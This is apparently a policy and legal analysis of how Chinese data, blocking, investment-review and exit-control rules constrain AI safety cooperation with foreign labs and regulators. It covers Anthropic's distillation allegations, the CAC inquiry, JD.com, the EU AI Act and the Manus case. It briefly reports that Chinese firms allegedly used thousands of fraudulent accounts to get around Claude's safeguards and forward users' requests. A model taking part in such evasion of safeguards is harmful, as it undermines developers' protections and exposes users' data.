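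A foreign safety institute that uses the agent is a customer and can receive the same warning. An institute that doesn't use it would normally have to wait for the public notice, even if it could help find other agents with the same weakness. This is how the rules hinder safety work most. Developers often build agents in similar ways, so a trick that works on one may work on a rival's, but the rival isn't the supplier of the flawed product. The Shanghai company can report the flaw to an American developer if it knows that the developer's agent has it too, but its legal case for doing so is weaker if it only suspects this.

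Now suppose the company learns at noon on Tuesday that attackers have used the flaw to steal data on two million people. It must report to the provincial CAC by four that afternoon. It must also meet the privacy law's separate duties to notify the authorities and the people affected.

### What Anthropic alleged

In September 2026 the CAC reportedly opened an inquiry into a much larger exposure of user data. It began with a foreign company's report.

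Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had been complaining about Chinese competitors for months. In February it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The purpose was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. No Chinese inquiry is known to have followed.

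Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, went further. It accused seven Chinese companies of distillation and alleged that two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude while those customers thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It alleged that both companies kept exchanges to train their own models. Xiaomi allegedly replayed saved conversations through Claude but didn't serve Claude's answers to its users.

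The examples were more damaging than the totals. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise had exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek had allegedly forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case system for a city's police and using citizens' national ID numbers.

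Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", and it could see the requests arriving on its own servers. But outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

If the allegations are true, the companies could have broken several Chinese rules. They would have sent personal information abroad without telling anyone, and perhaps important data without the required assessment. They may also have broken the filing rules, because the CAC approves a particular model for public use, and some users would have received answers from a foreign model it hadn't approved.

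### What is known about the inquiry

The inquiry is known only from press reports. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cited people with knowledge of the matter. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, relayed the report's claims that CAC staff had visited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices and interviewed executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. Officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the United States.

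The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to a post by Jing Yang, one of the reporters, quoted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba was not the focus, although Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it, far more than to anyone else. This suggests the CAC was much more worried about Chinese data leaving the country than about Chinese companies copying Claude. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other AI companies had begun their own audits.

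Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by 22 September, and the CAC had not decided on any penalty. No result appears to have become public by early December. DeepSeek still completed its export registration with the commerce ministry in October, so the inquiry evidently didn't stop its dealings with the rest of the government.

Chinese officials spoke publicly about distillation that month, but in response to the American government. Caixin Global (2026) reported that on 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. A foreign ministry spokesperson rejected the accusations the next day, before Anthropic's report came out. The commerce ministry said the American government's charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练*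 (2026). Neither statement confirms the CAC's inquiry. The Chinese government could, without contradicting itself, reject the charge of theft and investigate whether its own companies had leaked Chinese data.

### Why laboratories will remember it

Anthropic found the traffic on its own systems, so it didn't betray a confidence. The people whose passwords and ID numbers were in that traffic had a strong interest in knowing. The CAC seems to have done what a data regulator should do with a credible report of a leak. If the other companies' audits stop similar leaks, Chinese users will be better off.

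Even so, a lawyer at a Chinese laboratory could reasonably conclude that anything an American competitor learns about the company may appear in a public report that CAC officials then read. That matters because useful safety exchanges involve admitting failures. A developer might tell a foreign laboratory that its monitoring missed a dangerous user for six weeks, or that an agent leaked a client's files. If the foreign laboratory published this, the CAC, which must approve the Chinese company's next model, could question the company about data exports, late incident reports and its filing.

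American laboratories have their own reasons to withhold information. Anthropic is unlikely to explain its safeguards to companies that it believes used thousands of fake accounts to get around them. And if it privately warned Moonshot about a flaw in a Moonshot agent, Moonshot would have to pass the details to MIIT within two days.

The laboratories could agree beforehand on what each may publish and how much notice it must give. This would prevent some surprises, but the agreement couldn't allow a Chinese company to withhold a reportable flaw from its government or an American company to ignore a court order.

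## What happens when a foreign regulator or court asks for information?

A Chinese developer needs its government's approval before giving a foreign court or law enforcement body any data stored in China, even if the amount is small or the material is harmless. A developer can usually email an ordinary benchmark score to a foreign university without approval, but would probably need it to send the same score to a foreign regulator that can fine it.

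### Article 36

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* bars anyone in China from supplying data in response to a foreign request without the approval of Chinese authorities. The authorities handle these requests under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". Article 41 of the PIPL sets the same rules for personal information. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops people from obeying foreign demands.

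Neither article names the authority that approves requests. The Ministry of Justice explained the process for civil and commercial lawsuits in 2023, and the law firm Dacheng's *国际诉讼中,数据跨境传输如何做到合规?* (2024) summarises it. A foreign court sends its request to the Ministry of Justice under the Hague Evidence Convention, or to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs if its country has no relevant treaty with China. If officials approve, a Chinese court collects the evidence and the ministry that received the request sends back the result. The foreign judge can't question a witness in China directly, even by video.

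Foreign regulators have no published route like the one for courts. The Hague convention covers civil and commercial cases, and an AI regulator's inquiry is normally neither. In *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) noted that the Data Security Law didn't make clear which authority grants approval, and they expected detailed rules before long. No ministry is publicly known to have taken charge of requests from foreign AI regulators. The law also sets no deadline for an answer, so a developer could miss a foreign regulator's deadline while waiting for approval.

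A company that supplies data without approval faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach RMB 5 million (about $700,000), and officials can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the responsible managers up to RMB 500,000 each. If the data is personal, penalties under the PIPL may also apply.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can avoid the rule by volunteering the data. Dacheng treats voluntary submission as an ordinary data export, for example when a company gives documents to its opponent in a foreign lawsuit. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier drafts covered only data a foreign authority had requested, and that lawmakers removed this condition from the final text. They think a company also needs approval to volunteer data to a foreign authority. Their reading fits the wording better, at least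 when the recipient is an authority rather than a private opponent.

Where the data is kept matters much more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that Article 36 doesn't reach data that a company collects and stores directly abroad, even if it originated in China. But they think a Chinese company would still need approval to give a foreign authority a file that it had first moved out of China. If a foreign subsidiary hands over data stored in China, its Chinese parent's liability may depend on whether the parent knew about the handover, consented to it or controlled the data. A developer that expects questions from European regulators would therefore be wise to have a European subsidiary run some of its safety tests on European servers and keep the results there, subject to the export controls on the model itself.

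### The 2026 regulations

Article 36 restricts what companies may hand over. Since April 2026, the government has also been able to declare a foreign demand improper and forbid anyone from helping with it. The State Council's regulations on countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, dated 7 April and published on 13 April, are its first to deal specifically with foreign measures of this kind, according to *PRC Rules on Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

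The Ministry of Justice leads the assessment. Under Article 6, as translated in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials consider:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
- whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country;
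- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations;
- any other relevant factors.

If the ministry finds a measure improper, it can say so publicly. A Chinese company that still needs to comply with it can apply for an exemption, giving its reasons and the scope of what it wants to do. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* warns that the exemption process will help companies only if approval is clear and predictable.

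The regulations let officials inspect a company they suspect of assisting an improper measure, copy its documents and order it to change its conduct. Officials can also issue an order prohibiting compliance with the measure. A company that violates the order may face fines, exclusion from government procurement, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel. Chinese citizens and companies harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for compensation. Foreign organisations that promote or help carry out improper measures can be put on a list that bars Chinese companies from giving them data or working with them. In principle, this listing could affect a foreign testing contractor as well as a government.

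An exemption probably wouldn't replace approval under Article 36, because the laws on data security and judicial assistance take precedence where they differ from the regulations. A developer might therefore need both the exemption and the approval to answer a single request.

### JD.com

The ministry first used the regulations in May 2026, against an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The second case, in August, concerned the e-commerce company JD.com.

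JD.com agreed in 2025 to buy Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. On 28 May 2026, the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it act when money from a foreign government distorts the European market. The Commission suspected that JD.com had received cheap financing, tax breaks and grants from China. JD.com said the purchase was funded by private bank loans and its own cash, according to the Shenzhen commerce promotion centre's weekly trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

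On 19 August, the Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's "cross-border investigation" of Chinese entities improper and said nobody could carry it out or assist it. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) reports that the ministry objected because the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. The next day, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), the commerce ministry added that the demands had gone to banks in China and included details unrelated to the case. Neither ministry published the requests, so outsiders can't judge how excessive they were.

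Despite the announcement, JD.com offered Brussels concessions that same month, according to Reuters. The Commission approved the takeover on 3 November, though it found that Chinese subsidies were liable to distort the market. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) describes the conditions, which last ten years. JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms, offer its logistics and technology services to rival retailers on the same terms, and accept an independent trustee to monitor compliance. The trustee may well want to see financing documents held in China, which could raise the same problem again.

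It isn't publicly known whether JD.com or the banks had already supplied what the Commission wanted, or whether any of them applied for an exemption. But the case suggests an AI developer could keep negotiating with a foreign regulator after Beijing blocked part of the inquiry. It could offer commitments about its future conduct, or evidence held outside China.

The finding also applied only to the JD.com investigation, and the ministry isn't known to have declared any foreign AI rule improper. A developer asked about a model it sells in Europe is in a weaker position to object than a bank in China asked about a customer. If a regulator demanded records from the developer's Chinese cloud provider or data suppliers, the case would be much more like JD.com's.

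### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the foreign law most likely to test these rules. It requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Openly released models are exempt from these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

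That is a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export catalogue. DeepSeek's V3 falls below both, but a model that used 60 billion parameters per token would exceed the lower one after training on less than twice as many tokens as V3. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it published the weights.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model (through an online connection or, if necessary, the source code), and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

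Suppose the AI Office asked Moonshot for its file on a new Kimi model. Moonshot could point to anything in its published technical report, which the Office can already download. To hand over unpublished hacking scores stored in Beijing, Moonshot would need approval under Article 36, and it would also have to consider whether the scores counted as intelligence under the espionage rules. Sharing source code could also require export registration. The Office could test the public version through an ordinary account, but it would need Moonshot's cooperation to test the model without the usual safeguards.

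If Beijing refused, Moonshot would have to break either European or Chinese law. The European fine could be far larger than the RMB 5 million maximum under Article 36, but China can suspend the company's business at home. Moonshot would almost certainly obey Beijing. The Commission could then make it harder to sell Kimi in Europe, although it could do little about weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

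No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given the AI Office its technical documentation, or to have refused a request for it. Either could have happened without becoming public, because the Act requires officials to protect confidential information. The Commission also invited developers to sign a voluntary code of practice for meeting the Act's duties. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese company.

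### How DeepSeek answered regulators

The public record is better for privacy. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the app collected, where the data came from, and whether it was stored in China. The authority said DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

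In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers of German users' data to China, make them lawful, or withdraw its apps from German stores. The commissioner said DeepSeek did not comply, and in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. It appointed a local representative in February 2025, admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads. In April, the Korean regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a ByteDance affiliate. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped sending the prompts. It also revised its privacy policy, and it resumed downloads later that month.

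DeepSeek eventually engaged with Italy's competition authority as well. In January 2026, the authority announced it had closed a consumer protection case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law applied equally to the Italian and Korean privacy cases, so Chinese law doesn't explain the difference between them. DeepSeek's reported answer to Italy was about whether European law applied, not whether China would let it respond. It isn't known whether DeepSeek sought Chinese approval for what it told the Koreans. Zhou and colleagues note that the law defines data as any record of information, so on a literal reading even a written explanation might need approval. China isn't publicly known to have punished DeepSeek for its answers, which suggests that officials either approved them or didn't mind.

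### When is a request voluntary?

By its plain wording, Article 36 doesn't cover requests from a safety institute or private laboratory that can't compel an answer. The ordinary limits on data exports, secrets and technology still apply. The categories below are an interpretation of the law, because the authorities have not published a list.

| Who asks | Can it compel an answer? | Is Article 36 approval needed? |
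|---|---|---|
| Foreign court | Yes | Yes, if the data is stored in China |
| EU AI Office, under the AI Act | Yes | Very probably |
| EU AI Office, under its voluntary code | Joining is optional | Probably, because the same office enforces the Act |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Probably not |
| America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Unclear |
| Private foreign laboratory | No | No, unless the material is meant for an authority |

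The American centre is a hard case because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. Zhou and colleagues think "law enforcement" could cover any part of the US executive branch. Even if the term is read more narrowly, a Chinese developer might reasonably worry that its test results would reach the officials who decide which chips it can buy.

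Information shared privately can later be subject to compulsory disclosure. A court could order an American laboratory to produce a Chinese partner's safety report, or a law could require the laboratory to report a danger it learned about. The Chinese company may not have broken Article 36 if it sent the report in good faith to a private partner. Its defence would be much weaker if it knew that a regulator would receive the report. Any agreement between the two sides on what they may publish should therefore also cover official demands, and require each side to notify the other of them where the law allows.

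### Sovereignty and market access

China argues that foreign officials shouldn't gather information on its territory without its consent. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) quotes Jian Junbo of Fudan University as saying that China would not let any country use its own law to claim jurisdiction over matters inside China. The commerce ministry wants governments to settle requests for information between themselves.

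This is a respectable position, and the EU takes a similar one on its own data. Under Article 48 of its General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order or official demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may still apply. The EU has also had a blocking statute against some American sanctions since 1996.

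The counter-argument is that a regulator may ask for information as a condition of entering its market. China does this too when the CAC reviews a chatbot's safety tests before launch. In its 2026 regulations, China also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with China. By that standard, selling a model to Europeans is enough of a connection for European regulators to ask how the developer tested it.

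Chinese critics make a better case when they complain about selective enforcement. Liu (2026), in *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works*, reports that most EU foreign subsidy investigations have targeted Chinese companies. Liu quotes Jian as saying the subsidy rules are not indefensible in themselves but will lose credibility if this pattern continues. The AI Act's compute threshold is less vulnerable to that complaint because it applies to American and European developers too.

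The market-access argument is strongest when a European regulator asks a developer about a model it sells in Europe, and much weaker when the regulator asks a Chinese bank or supplier that sells nothing there. China could accept this distinction without giving up its claim to sovereignty by naming an office to approve safety disclosures and setting a deadline for its decisions. Until it does, a developer that wants to answer a foreign AI regulator may not know which ministry to ask for approval.

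## What did the Manus case show about enforcement?

In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI company it had bought four months earlier. Manus was based in Singapore by then, but a Chinese team had founded it and built much of its technology in China. The case shows that Beijing will undo a finished deal even if the company sold is based abroad. It is much less clear what other companies should avoid, because the published decision is one sentence long.

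### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding. The company dates to 2022, when it was called Butterfly Effect and sold a browser extension (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). It launched the agent in March 2025, and videos of it working spread quickly. The next month, Manus raised $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

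The company left China partly because of that money. The United States had begun restricting American investment in some Chinese AI businesses in January 2025. According to Semafor, Manus moved to Singapore that summer, almost immediately after the US Treasury raised questions. Zhang (2025) reported that Butterfly Effect had already registered a Singapore company in August 2023, under a parent in the Cayman Islands. Manus also cut its Chinese workforce and concentrated on customers abroad.

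Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that put the price above $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The deal closed the same month, and Meta began absorbing the business.

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would assess whether the acquisition complied with Chinese law. In March, the NDRC, the state planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country (Reuters, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving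 country*, 2026).

Both news agencies were relaying the *Financial Times*, which cited three unnamed people. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). So the exit bans are well reported but not officially confirmed, and no government agency has published a legal basis for them.

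The NDRC's investment review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April, less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. Meta replied that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

### How the unwinding ended

Meta complied, and from the start of June it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described reports later that month that Manus's early investors planned to buy it back and that the company might reorganise as a joint venture incorporated in China. Whether Manus formed the joint venture is not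 public.

In August, Manus told customers it had to delete data that some of them had generated since Meta bought the company. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) cites "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" without naming any. The affected users lost access for two days but could back up their data beforehand and restore it afterwards. Because users could restore the same data, the deletion looks more like a formal break with Meta than an attempt to keep the information from anyone.

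Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September under its three founders, Xiao, Ji and Zhang Tao. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) cites market sources saying that three earlier shareholders, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), had paid Meta $2 billion.

The founders' position is less certain. In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing planned to lift the exit bans and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which relayed the report, added that regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the separation. Neither the approval nor the end of the bans appears to have been announced. If the bans lasted until that report, the two men had been unable to go home for about five months.

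### Which law did China use?

MOFCOM's January statement said that companies must obey Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data or make cross-border acquisitions. Apart from the rules on data transfers, this meant that three sets of rules could apply.

| Rules | What they control | What they could have caught | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export | Moving listed technology out of China | The transfer of Manus's software and methods to Singapore, and then to Meta | MOFCOM raised it; no published finding |
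| Outbound investment | Chinese investments in businesses abroad | The creation of the offshore companies | MOFCOM raised it; no published finding |
| Foreign investment security review | Foreign investments in China that could affect national security | Meta's control of a business with Chinese roots | The review office used it to prohibit the deal |

The export rules would have been hard to apply to Manus's product, which coordinated several AI models rather than being one itself. The export catalogue had no entry specifically for AI agents at the time, so officials would have had to place the product under an older entry.

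The security review gave regulators far more room to act. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at JunHe in Beijing, explains how it works in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The rules, which took effect in 2021, cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including new businesses, purchases of shares or assets, and investment "through other means". The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the reviews.

Investors must file before making any investment in the military sector. They must also file before gaining control of a business in another field important to national security, such as key technologies or important internet products. A majority stake counts as control, as does a smaller one that lets the investor materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. It isn't public whether Meta or Manus ever filed.

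A full review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve a deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, they can order the parties to sell the shares or restore the situation before the deal. The Manus decision came 109 days after MOFCOM's announcement, but nobody has said when the formal review began, so outsiders can't tell whether the office kept to its timetable.

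It is also unclear why the office blocked the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the office, acting "in accordance with laws and regulations", prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The statement doesn't identify a threat to national security or name Meta.

Zhou infers several motives: the loss of agent technology developed in China, the movement of Chinese data and engineers abroad, an apparent attempt to escape regulation by moving to Singapore, and the benefit to an American rival. All are plausible, but other companies would draw different lessons from each. If data was the problem, the next founder could leave the Chinese data behind. If the buyer was the problem, a sale to a European company might go through. If officials objected to losing the engineers, there may be no acceptable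 way to sell such a company to foreigners.

### Authority over a company in Singapore

Formally, the deal took place outside China. Chambers notes that the buyer was incorporated in Delaware and that Manus's operator, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., was registered in Singapore. China's review covers foreign investment *in China*, so officials needed a link between the deal and China.

Chinese regulators had at least two arguments that the rules applied to Manus. The first is that Manus grew out of companies registered in Beijing, and the rules cover indirect investment, so buying an offshore parent can count as buying what it owns in China. The second is broader. Zhou says Chinese regulators look at substance over form, so they consider where a company developed its technology, where its key people come from and where it gathered its data. On that view, Manus was still a Chinese business despite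 its foreign address.

The first argument gets weaker the more fully a company has left China, but the second hardly weakens. The office didn't state in its decision which argument it relied on. It prohibited the acquisition of "the Manus project" without specifying which legal entity was in China.

China also had practical leverage over the two founders that didn't depend on either argument. It could not easily have enforced an order against Meta in California, but the founders had come to Beijing when the NDRC called. Singapore didn't contest the outcome. According to Caixin, it said in July that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

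Many Chinese-founded companies have used Singapore in this way for its access to foreign capital and quick visas, a practice people in the industry call "Singapore-washing". American officials have also looked past such arrangements. They still treated TikTok as a Chinese company even though it based key operations in Singapore under a Singaporean chief executive (Fortune, 2026). Zhou compares the Chinese review to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which also has broad discretion and gives more weight to substance than structure. This similarity makes it hard for either government to object to the other's method.

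### One bad deal, or a warning to everyone?

Commentary in Chinese state media supports the narrow reading. The CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian says in the title of a commentary that the ban is not a ban on AI companies going abroad. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* also relays the view that selling the whole company to foreign investors carried significant risk. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI quoted by Semafor, puts more weight on how Manus left. Shao argues that a company is supposed to build up a real business in Singapore over time, but Manus treated the move as a last-minute step.

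Others see the case as a general claim by Beijing over anything that began in China. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says Beijing saw Manus as a Chinese-origin AI capability and is determined to keep such talent and intellectual property in China. Zhou warns that moving a company offshore won't necessarily protect its sale from review if Chinese technology, people and data created its core value. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China was "willing to play hardball" over AI talent, and compared the ban with US export controls and investment curbs.

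Later events mostly favour the narrow reading. According to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, regulators reportedly told Manus that its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta. Manus said in August that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. Xiao planned to go back. If Beijing had wanted to bring the company's people and code back to China, it could have pressed for much more, because the founders were in the country.

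But the broad reading is right about how far the power extends. Nothing in the decision limits it to full takeovers, American buyers or hurried departures, and the office can apply the same reasoning to the next company without explaining itself. A founder who moved to Singapore years ago and wants to sell to a Japanese firm has a better case than Manus had, but still wouldn't know the answer before asking the NDRC.

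### Effects on founders and companies

The damage to Manus was smaller than it first looked. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital, with Tencent among the investors. Deutscher cites a Bloomberg report that the round was expected to value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. The shareholders who bought it back had apparently doubled their money on paper within weeks. Meta stepped up work on its own agents instead.

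There is less evidence of wider effects. RSIS cites a report in The Edge Singapore about a Chinese billionaire who overhauled an AI start-up after the warning from the Manus case. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) notes that China's securities regulator was tightening its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which a Chinese business lists its shares through an offshore parent. This happened at about the same time as the Manus case, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

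Claims about the decision's wider effects are mostly predictions. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes it as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, and predicts significant consequences for American venture funds and buyers. Su thought it could deter other American acquisitions. Both predictions are probably right, but there is no public count of deals that founders abandoned or moves they cancelled. Law firms that advise on such transactions also have a reason to stress the danger.

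### What it means for safety cooperation

The Manus order is a poor precedent for blocking a joint safety test, because the rule that stopped Meta doesn't apply where no ownership is transferred. If Britain's AI Security Institute tested a Chinese model under an ordinary agreement, it would acquire no shares or control, so the investment review office would have nothing to review.

The review could matter if an investment came with safety terms. If an American laboratory bought 15 percent of a Chinese developer on condition that it could veto the release of a dangerous model, the parties would probably have to file first. Even with such a small stake, the veto could easily count as material influence over the company's decisions or technology. A joint safety laboratory set up as a new company in China would also be a foreign investment, but it would need a filing only if it fell within one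 of the sensitive categories. Partners can avoid the question of filing by cooperating under a contract.

The Singapore part of the case is more relevant because a Chinese-founded developer might move its safety team there in the hope of sharing its methods freely. If the team developed those methods in Beijing, officials could ask how the methods left the country, as Zhou thinks they did with Manus's software. The company would be in a stronger position if it did the work in Singapore from the start and kept records to prove it.

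The exit bans did not depend on whether the founders still owned any of the company. Officials imposed them during an inquiry, months before the exit rules of September 2026. No safety researcher is publicly known to have faced an exit ban for working with foreigners, and a $2 billion sale to Meta is a far bigger matter than a week of testing. Even so, a researcher in Singapore who is called to Beijing about a foreign project now has reason to wonder whether they will be allowed to leave.

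## Who may travel abroad and meet foreign counterparts?

Most people who work in Chinese AI can still travel abroad and meet foreign researchers. Founders, executives and leading researchers, the people foreign laboratories most want to meet, reportedly can't do so freely. In 2026 officials began requiring some of them to get approval before any foreign trip, under an unpublished rule. Press coverage often confuses this rule with the published exit and entry regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026, which are narrower.

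### From advice to approval

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Executives who went anyway had to tell the authorities their plans before leaving and brief them afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, a Reuters summary carried by The Korea Times. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and no legal basis for the travel advice or the reporting requirement is publicly known.

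On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced, strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). This requirement was stricter than the 2025 advice, which concerned one country and which founders could ignore, because it covered all foreign travel and officials could refuse approval.

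The sources were again unnamed, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). The curbs reportedly apply to founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca (2026) writes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that it is unclear whether officials choose people by seniority or by role. The cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank relays that neither company responded to requests for comment and that the curbs were not necessarily a direct result of the Manus affair.

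*中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) describes how China has for years restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies. The state usually employs these people or controls the body that does, so it can require them to get permission to travel as a condition of the job. It doesn't employ DeepSeek's engineers, so officials would need another basis for requiring them to get permission, and they haven't published one.

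On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the requirement now also applied to some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (黃, 2026). This isn't a total travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. Two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several specialists that their relatives' trips need clearance, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026). Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

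The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, suggests that the September regulations provided the legal basis for this extension. The text of the regulations doesn't seem to support this, since it doesn't require spouses to get permission for holidays.

### What the September regulations allow

The State Council approved the regulations on 29 June, Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July, and the government published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Many of the 19 articles deal with ordinary matters such as travel warnings, visa fraud and agencies that help with paperwork. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds.

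| What the citizen did | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
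| Broke export control, technology trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another State Council department | No fixed term |

AI developers have most reason to worry about the ground for exit restrictions that covers export control and technology trade. To use it, officials need both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials can't use this ground against someone just because of their occupation or employer. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the rules specifically target people in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry.

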